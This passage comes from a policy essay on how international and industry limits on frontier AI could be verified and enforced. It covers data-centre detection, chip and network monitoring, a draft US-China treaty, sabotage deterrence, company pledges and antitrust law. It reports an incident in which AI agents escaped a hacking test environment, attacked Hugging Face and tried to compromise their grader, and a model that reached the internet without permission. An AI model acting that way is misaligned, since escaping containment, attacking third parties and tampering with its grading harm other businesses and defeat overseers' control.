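| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant too big for the building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's or supermarket's | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |

Only a large, conspicuous site could break the higher limit within about a year, but a site that looks like a supermarket could break the lower limit in a month. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improve, so satellites would become less useful for detecting breaches each year.

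The claim that satellites can detect data centres with as few as about 10,000 chips depends on one study. Its software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four of those. Intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody was trying to hide the data centres in that study, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that determined concealment might work even for sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

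Electricity records have a similar weakness. A power company would notice a customer that draws 10 megawatts day and night, but chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines do this too. A government hiding a site would also control the records. The site could even be under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that 100,000 chips could train a model there, but that the constant repairs would be extremely difficult and might reveal the site.

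### Checking what the declared chips are doing

Inspectors could visit declared data centres now, without new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. But inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors who learn enough to catch a breach may also learn trade or military secrets, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

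Software can often tell from a cluster's power use and network traffic whether it is training a model. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy in tests on ten types of model, but the users in these tests were cooperative. Nobody has systematically tested what happens when a developer disguises training as other work. Even without disguise, false alarms could be a problem. If one job in a hundred breaks the rules, and the software misjudges 5 per cent of both the jobs that break the rules and those that don't, more than four out of five alarms will be false.

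Checks built into the chips could reveal more. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but its owner can tamper with the counter. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use, or at least five and a half years in total. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 240 by then. The built-in checks might arrive too late unless the agreement also slowed research.

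Rivals would also have to trust each other's chips, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it (Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025). China could not be sure what else an American chip was reporting, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese one.

Separate devices attached to existing hardware avoid some of these difficulties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes taps that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Both sides could build and inspect these devices together because they don't need the most advanced manufacturing. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might produce them in as little as several months.

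The recordings need not reveal a developer's secrets. A device computes a short code from the data it monitors. The code does not reveal the data, but if anyone later altered the data, they would no longer match the code. The developer takes the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the code and test whether the training followed the rules. The inspectors learn only the result. If this worked, it would come close to the perfect inspection in Coe and Vaynman's model.

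Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a small demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined all inspected a piece of code, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data. The demonstration relied on commercial technology that was not designed to withstand an attack by a great power. Baker and colleagues also caution that many of the devices they describe have not yet been built or stress-tested. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

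A recording device also provides no information about an undeclared data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that goes into and out of a cluster, but explicitly excludes the problem of undeclared data centres.

### Employees, evaluators and spies

The methods that need the least preparation rely on people. Baker and colleagues propose protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, interviewing staff, and using national intelligence agencies. These are three of their six "layers" of verification, and the other three are the chip checks, network taps and sensors. Baker and colleagues can't say how well whistleblowing would work, because that depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are.

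If 200 people know about a breach and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. With 20 people it is 18 per cent. The Soviet biological weapons programme kept its scale secret for years despite its huge staff, so the chance per person must be far lower in a closed state that punishes informers severely. Whistleblowing may also become less effective as AI systems take over research, because a secret project would then need fewer people.

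Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees. Amodei calls them the key step in making promises to slow down verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check that the company follows its safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. They could also see research plans and how much of the research is done by AI systems, which can't be learned from satellite images or power meters.

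So far, evaluators depend on the consent of the company they are watching. Mowshowitz welcomes the idea but complains that companies, to protect their intellectual property, have not given evaluators the full access they promised. A company could also hide a project from its evaluators, though that would be difficult if the project needed many of its staff and chips. Evaluators who satisfy the American public may also not satisfy the Chinese government, which would have to rely on their reports.

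According to Harack and colleagues, intelligence agencies can learn roughly what a rival is doing without its consent, such as how many chips and power stations it is building, but they can't reliably follow all the computations in its data centres. An agency that finds a breach may be unable to show its evidence without exposing its source. The accused party can then deny the breach, as China denies the American claim that it conducted a nuclear test in 2020.

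### What is hardest to see

New training methods can undermine a limit on computing power without anybody breaking it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Researchers can develop such an idea with few chips, and outsiders may see no sign of it until somebody uses it to train a large model.

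A developer could also spread its training over many small sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each have as much computing power as one site with 10,000, but none of them looks unusual from above. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Those are small models by current standards. Harack and colleagues assume that this method will eventually work almost as well as training in one place. If so, monitoring would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

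AI research by AI systems may be the hardest activity to detect, because it can take place in a declared data centre on permitted chips. A company that obeyed a limit on training could still run thousands of copies of an existing model to design its successor. This might look the same as serving customers on a power meter. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concentrates on unauthorised development and leaves the use of AI systems for AI research to future work. Amodei now wants the law to set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Whoever enforced those limits would have to know what each company was using its models for internally.

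A delay in detecting this kind of research could be especially harmful. Suppose the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every four months, which is close to recent estimates. A party that cheats undetected for eight months gains two doublings, for example from tasks that take a person two days to tasks that take eight days. If the others need another four months to respond, it gains a third. In the earlier model, a longer detection lag made a decisive lead more likely. Annual inspections would allow three doublings between visits, though nobody knows how many a decisive lead would take.

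### A draft treaty with two states in charge

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a complete draft agreement by Scher and colleagues in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so each government could veto the other's runs. Smaller runs would need no permission. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10²³.

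Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. The largest permitted private cluster, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Each country would have 120 days to find and register its chips, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. The draft also bans research that would make general AI models more capable. Scher and colleagues accept that such bans are normally a bad idea, but argue that better methods would otherwise make the limits on computing power useless.

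Scher and colleagues propose an executive council that could act only by consensus, with the United States and China as its first members and room for other powers to join. They wanted few decision-makers so that the agreement could adapt quickly, but they hope that nearly every country will eventually comply. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not impose the pause on anyone else, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

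These limits are strict. Kimi K2.5 used almost six times as much computing power as the draft allows, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for such an agreement, and they suggest starting with openness and confidence-building. Two governments that both expected a catastrophe might accept the draft, but a government that considered the danger remote would see little reason to give up a valuable technology and let a rival's inspectors examine its training code and data.

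The draft also leaves the chips intact so that people can keep using today's AI. A government that decided to break the agreement openly could therefore start a large training run within days, and the others would need a penalty that worked almost as fast.

### Penalties

Cutting off access to rented chips is the quickest penalty, and it might work against a developer that depends on them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 advanced chips. But the penalty does not affect chips that a developer owns, and a developer that loses access may find another provider in a country that does not cooperate.

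Future chips could need a regularly renewed licence to keep working. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence expires drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. This penalty would apply even to chips that a country had already bought, but no country wants a rival to be able to switch off its computers. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown would make abuse less likely, but any government whose approval was essential could block a shutdown to protect an ally.

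These penalties suit the United States much better than China, which can't cut American developers off from American chips. China could use other economic penalties, such as limiting exports of rare-earth metals, as it did in 2025. Such sanctions usually take months or years to have an effect, and they didn't stop North Korea from getting a nuclear bomb. Either country could also respond to a breach by resuming its own training, perhaps within days if it had kept its chips and staff ready. But that threat is weak against a rival that expects to gain a decisive lead, and carrying it out would restart the race.

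### Threats of sabotage

The last resort in MIRI's draft is for other countries to disrupt the forbidden project themselves. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a strategy on this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that any state that tried to dominate the others with AI would face sabotage before it succeeded, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. If every state knows this, none should try, and restraint would be tacit, without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that deterred both sides in the Cold War. They also recommend building data centres away from cities and making clear in advance how each side would escalate.

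The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everybody can see, whereas a saboteur has to judge how close the rival's project is to success and act before it gets there. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that states might miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Researchers at RAND doubted that sabotage would reliably stop a project and warned that it could lead to a wider war.

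Even a careful government might attack a harmless project. If it would lose 100 from a rival's decisive lead and 20 from attacking, it does better to attack once it thinks the lead is more than 20 per cent likely. At 20 per cent, four out of five attacks would hit a project that was never going to produce such a lead. The risk rises with the number of powers able to attack, because the most alarmed one decides whether an attack happens, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse.

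Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that rivals can learn a lot by spying on AI companies, whose security is often weak. They also argued that threats can deter even when nobody has defined exactly what would trigger them, and that a state can begin with limited sabotage. This reply is more convincing for cyberattacks than for air strikes, because a mistaken cyberattack does less harm. But limited sabotage may delay a rival only briefly. Around 2010 a computer worm destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iran soon replaced them.

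A threat of sabotage could still support an agreement. If both sides expect an attack on any suspicious project, each has a reason to accept inspections that show its own projects are harmless. MIRI's draft would make the threat more credible by gathering chips into fewer places, where other countries could disable them more easily. Concentrating the chips would also make them easier targets in an ordinary war.

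### Chips and uranium

Many of these proposals use nuclear inspection as their model, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities. The comparison fits some features of AI better than others.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Highly enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips, though about 20 million exist |
| How much a builder needs | Kilograms, a known and fairly stable amount | Unknown, and falling as methods improve |
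| What is visible | Large plants; radiation that instruments can measure | Large data centres, but not what they compute |
| Civilian use | Most reactor fuel needs more enrichment for a bomb | The same chips, and often the same model, serve both uses |
| Copying | Every bomb needs more material | Anyone with the weights can copy them cheaply |

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable instrument can yet show that an AI system is dangerous. An agreement therefore has to limit computing power, which is only a rough guide to the danger.

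Some features of AI would help an inspector. Every chip can carry its own number, and a computer can keep an exact record of what it has done, whereas measurements of nuclear material always have a margin of error. Software can also examine secret data without retaining it, which a human inspector can't do. Ansari argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can detect tampering. Nuclear inspectors use seals to do this.

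Those advantages apply only to chips that inspectors know about. A hidden data centre could escape inspection, as Iraq's undeclared nuclear sites did in the 1980s. A breach would also be harder to undo than a nuclear one. After South Africa dismantled its bombs, inspectors could compare the uranium it handed over with its production records. No similar check could show that a company had deleted every copy of a forbidden model.

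## What AI companies and governments have agreed so far

Schemes for monitoring chips and punishing violators depend on an agreed limit. By early December 2026, no two rivals had publicly agreed on a specific limit for frontier AI, although companies and governments had made many narrower promises.

### Promises with conditions

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each company promised to decide which risks it considered intolerable and publish a policy for dealing with them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below a threshold, regardless of what its rivals did. But each company set its own threshold and could change it, and no outside body could penalise a company for breaking the promise.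 Four more companies signed later, and by March 2025, 12 of the 20 had published policies, but Zhipu had not.

Some of these policies came to depend on what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous models. The new version allows OpenAI to relax those safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not add much to the overall risk. Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

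One argument for such clauses is that safeguards on other companies' models may protect the public very little once a careless company has released a dangerous model. But the clauses don't deter the careless company, which loses nothing when its rivals relax their rules. This makes them different from the threats that sustain cooperation in a repeated game. Anthropic's condition is also weak because, if the leading companies are only a few months apart, none of them may have a significant lead. Two companies with the same policy could then both carry on, even if both would gladly stop together.

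The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July described this problem, saying that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Besides Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, the signatories included Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. *Pacing the Frontier* also quotes John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, who hoped that laboratories would start designing the tools for a joint slowdown before the government got involved.

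### Agreement within hours

That month an accident gave the companies a more urgent reason to slow down. During a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 AI agents, most running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped the environment meant to contain them. Hundreds then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to compromise the program grading them.

By early September OpenAI was considering a joint slowdown. Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the company might pace its work, possibly alongside other labs. According to Wired, OpenAI also asked members of Congress whether this would be legal.

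In his first essay, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make their models safer. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could take alone.

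The replies came the same day. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Altman agreed companies needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed.

A few days later Altman explained what he had agreed to. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* quotes him as saying that pacing does not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an argument that the work will be safe, before any major training run it expects to increase capability significantly. Altman said companies could start such measures without waiting for legislation.

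The promise about evaluators has been partly kept. Anthropic has begun working with them, but Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given them everything an employee could see. In November the non-profit evaluator METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account hostile to Amodei's plan, so readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. If METR is right, Anthropic was progressing unusually fast while calling for the industry to slow down.

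### Pauses and new models

OpenAI stopped some work before anyone else had promised to do the same. In August it announced that it had suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them reached the internet without permission. OpenAI says this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

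Anthropic's six-week training delay did not depend on rivals either, and Amodei has said he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January. Anthropic is also withholding new frontier models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment and security, with more than 100 to follow.

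Companies kept releasing models. On 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Anthropic followed on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2 and the more powerful Mythos 5.2, which it offered only to vetted organisations. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The companies broke no promise, since none had agreed to stop selling models, and they had probably begun work on most of these models before September. Dianne Penn, a manager at Anthropic, told CNBC that the company had called for pacing, not pausing.

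Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic's delay was motivated by restraint. In late October, the company disclosed in its share prospectus that it had postponed training a new model for more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. After Amodei presented the delay as a step towards pacing, one critic on social media accused him of relabelling a missed schedule as moral restraint. Amodei says no particular incident caused the delay.

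An AI company can't tell whether a rival's late model means restraint or technical trouble, just as Green and Porter's cartel members couldn't tell whether a low price meant cheating or weak demand. A company that holds back may therefore get no credit, which gives its rivals less reason to do the same. Evaluators could help by confirming that a company had been ready to train a model and chose to wait.

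If the schedule would otherwise have held, the delay was a substantial sacrifice, since six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Amodei believes voluntary steps can also spread without agreement. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Altman's immediate promise to match the evaluators fits this account. But evaluators reduce a company's secrecy without slowing it much, and rivals may be slower to copy a practice that delays their next model.

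### A waiting period or a threshold

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits. They would not exceed a given level of capability until they reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Altman endorsed the idea, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date for it.

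The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual words. If a model gave one word a probability of one half and the next a probability of one eighth, its perplexity would be 4. A better model would give the actual words higher probabilities and so have a lower perplexity. OpenAI has decided to publish its perplexity over time, although the figures are sensitive, so that companies have a common measure of progress.

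A numerical limit is clearer than a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities". But companies can compare perplexities only if they test their models on the same text, and a model that saw the text in training will score too well. Developers can also make a model far more capable after it has learned to predict text, for example by reinforcement learning or by giving it tools, and perplexity may not reflect the improvement. OpenAI accepts that other tests would have to accompany perplexity.

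Amodei's proposal of 30 November would instead impose a waiting period. Congress would forbid companies to use a new frontier model in research on its successors for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the ban. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. According to The Business Times, he also wants the government or licensed testers to be able to block a release, and the government to be able to halt work on a model too powerful to contain.

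Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which the mathematician Olle Häggström calls hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that the most dangerous systems are six model generations away. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. The legal version might therefore provide something like the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September, but the voluntary version can't. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because a company can continue its research with older models while it waits.

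A waiting period and a threshold also affect the leading company's lead differently. Suppose the leader trains a model 90 days before its closest rival trains one as good. If both must wait 90 days before using their models in research, the leader can start on day 90 and the rival on day 180, so the leader keeps its lead. If only the leader waits, both can start on day 90 and it loses its lead. Under a threshold, the leader has to stop when it reaches the threshold, while the rival can continue until it gets there too. If the leader then takes more than 90 days to meet the safety requirement, it loses its lead even though both companies have complied.

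A company that expects to be ahead would therefore tend to prefer a waiting period, while one that expects to be behind would tend to prefer a threshold. Fearon expected this kind of disagreement to delay agreements. Amodei and Altman may have chosen their designs for other reasons, and a law could combine the two. But until companies agree on a design, they have no shared rule that anyone could check whether they follow.

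### Whether the law allows a joint slowdown

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's owner in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs cite the replies of 12 September as evidence and say the coordination began to form with the employees' statement in July. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

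American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements, such as price-fixing and plain limits on output, are illegal whatever their benefits. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. It considers such an agreement much riskier than a joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable.

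A safety motive may not make an agreement between competitors legal. In the 1970s the American engineers' professional society forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). It held that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The plaintiffs in the AI case similarly argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

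AI companies could argue that they are protecting the whole public as well as their customers, but so could engineers, because an unsafe bridge also endangers people who did not hire the engineer. A better argument under the rule of reason might be that common standards would strengthen competition, because customers would buy more from an industry they trusted.

The plaintiffs also have to prove that there was an agreement. Rivals who watch one another and independently make the same choice do not break the law. Three of the defendants released models in the following weeks, which should help the defence, since it is hard to name a product that the companies jointly withheld. The releases also suggest that any understanding they reached on 12 September had little effect on what they sold.

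Current and former antitrust enforcers mostly think companies need no exemption to cooperate on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited any laboratory with a concern to come and discuss it. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law already allows genuine collaboration on safety and security. Lina Khan, who used to chair the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the officials' model is a 2014 statement that allowed companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. That statement does not cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases, so officials who say cooperation on safety is legal are not necessarily approving the common limits that Pachocki wants.

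The government could give companies cover in several ways.

| Route | Who would act | What it would provide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidance | Justice Department, FTC | A public account of what enforcers would tolerate | Customers could still sue |
| Business-review letter | Justice Department | An answer about one specific plan | Customers could still sue, and the companies need a plan |
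| Exemption | Congress | Protection from private lawsuits too | Opposition in both parties |
| A law that slows every company | Congress | No need for companies to agree with one another | President Trump opposes broad restrictions |

An existing law on joint research gives partial protection. If companies notify the government of a joint venture and later lose a private lawsuit, they face only ordinary damages instead of the usual triple damages. But the law was written for companies that do research together, not for companies that agree to do less of it.

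Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. Altman thinks companies need not wait for one. His view is reasonable for evaluators and safety cases, which each company can adopt alone, but less convincing for shared limits, where the legal risk is greatest.

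### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep newcomers out. Sacks has made the same complaint. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that laboratories that can afford many lawyers would end up writing the rules that apply to them. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would decide how fast everyone's technology should advance (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

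OpenAI answers that it wants many companies to succeed and that common standards should allow for different technical approaches. Amodei's proposed law would apply to frontier laboratories, so a start-up well behind them would not have to wait. He also opposes using federal law to block most stricter state rules and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, two positions that a company interested only in protecting itself would be unlikely to take.

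The critics' case is stronger against audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators than against a waiting period. A waiting period slows the leaders and makes it easier for a newcomer to catch up, at least until it reaches the frontier. The other measures favour large companies, because they cost a small company about as much as a large one. If an audit costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Congress could reduce this problem by paying for the audits or exempting small developers whose models are far from the frontier.

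Gomez objects to who would decide the limits, and lower costs would not change that. Private companies setting their own limits could choose ones that suited them. A public agency would be more accountable, though Le Pogam doubts this. He complains that Amodei writes at length about keeping AI under control but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

### The White House Accord

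President Trump called the fear that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. All five leading American developers and the main supplier of their chips had signed the same document within 17 days of Amodei's essay.

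The accord has four parts. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work. An external auditor or evaluator will check them independently, and a committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure any problems are fixed. The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely". The companies also promise to meet and set common standards.

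None of the accord's four parts limits how fast a company may advance or how capable its models may become. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, so one company's clean report may mean less than another's. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to.

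The accord is what Downs and colleagues would call a shallow agreement, because it requires its members to do little that they would not have done anyway. That also helps explain why everybody signed. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had told the laboratories to police themselves without a cartel, but he welcomed the accord as a significant step. He and the president would probably have rejected an accord that limited the pace of AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

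The accord now has some deadlines. After a meeting with the six companies on 3 December, the White House announced that each would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By then, the companies will also announce how they plan to introduce their internal controls. They have promised to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance, CNA (2026) reports. These promises are easy to check because they set deadlines for concrete steps, such as hiring an auditor. But a company that misses a deadline faces only embarrassment, and meeting every deadline does not limit how fast a company can train its next model.

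If Congress or the companies later agree on a limit, the auditors will already know each company's systems, so they will be able to check compliance sooner than newcomers could. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

### The United States and China

In his September essay, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thought the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons. A joint system for testing models before release would be harder, followed by a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and then a general slowdown or pause. He compared the speed limit to treaties that capped the number of nuclear missiles without removing either side's deterrent, and argued that each country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast.

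The two governments' agreements so far fall short of even the first of these levels. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American statement called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

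An incident channel could still prevent a serious mistake. If a swarm of agents like the one in July attacked Chinese computers, China might take it for an attack by the American government. A prompt explanation would help, if China believed it. But the channel covers only accidents that a government chooses to report, so it does not reveal what either country is secretly training.

Neither the United States nor China has shown much interest in slowing down. Trump responded to calls for pacing by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The state-run *China Daily* described Amodei's plan as a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Chinese state media also presented the plan as a response to Chinese competition and pointed out that Amodei openly wants to widen the American lead.

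China has some grounds for suspicion. In his second essay, Amodei supported three bills that would tighten export restrictions, including one requiring closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. Members of Congress were negotiating to include them in a defence bill that has to pass before the end of 2026. Amodei argues that a larger lead would let American companies slow down without being overtaken. To China, however, the policy looks like a request to accept limits from a country trying to keep it behind. China would have more reason to listen if the United States offered something in return, such as access to chips under inspection, but Amodei's plan keeps the export controls whatever China does.

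### Why words came before limits

The table lists the main steps and whether each depended on what rivals did.

| Step | Who took or proposed it | Dependent on rivals? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | No | 12 had published policies by March 2025 |
| Pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Anthropic | Since February 2026 | Applies only with a significant lead |
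| Training pauses, August and September | OpenAI | No | August pause over after two weeks |
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic, OpenAI | No | Begun, with incomplete access |
| Six-week training delay | Anthropic | No | Due to end in January |
| 14-day wait before research use | Anthropic | No | Too recent to judge |
| Common capability limits | OpenAI | Yes | No level or date |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Amodei, for Congress to require | Binds all American frontier laboratories | Not law |
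| White House Accord | Six companies and Trump | No | First deadline on 31 December |
| Incident channel and dialogue | United States, China | Needs both | Announced in September |

The companies have carried out only measures that each could take alone. Even that is more than game theory predicts for a simple prisoner's dilemma, but they may have acted out of self-interest. A developer whose agents have just attacked another business needs to fix the problem whatever its rivals do, and one about to sell shares has reason to protect its secrets.

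Antitrust law is an obstacle to going further, but probably not the main one. A company could test the law by asking the Justice Department to review a specific limit, but the companies have not yet agreed on one. It is unsurprising that they still disagree over terms after eleven weeks. Five naval powers reached agreement in about the same time in 1922, but their negotiations opened with an American list of ships to scrap, and the negotiators were governments that could bind their own shipyards.

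The companies may also want a limit less than their leaders say. If they are in an assurance game, they are already holding back a little and would hold back more if they trusted each other to do the same. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they benefit from publicly calling for restraint but would still race under any agreement they could break without being detected. Both accounts fit what the companies have done since September, because nobody has yet offered them a lawful common limit with a way to check compliance.

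Congress could make such an offer. The Democrats won sweeping victories in the November elections, and the new Congress is likely to debate AI rules, though Trump could veto them. If a bill set a waiting period or a threshold that applied equally to every frontier developer, the companies could no longer blame antitrust law or their American rivals for going faster than they wished, though they could still cite competition from China. Their lobbying over the details of such a bill would be better evidence of what they want than anything they wrote on 12 September.
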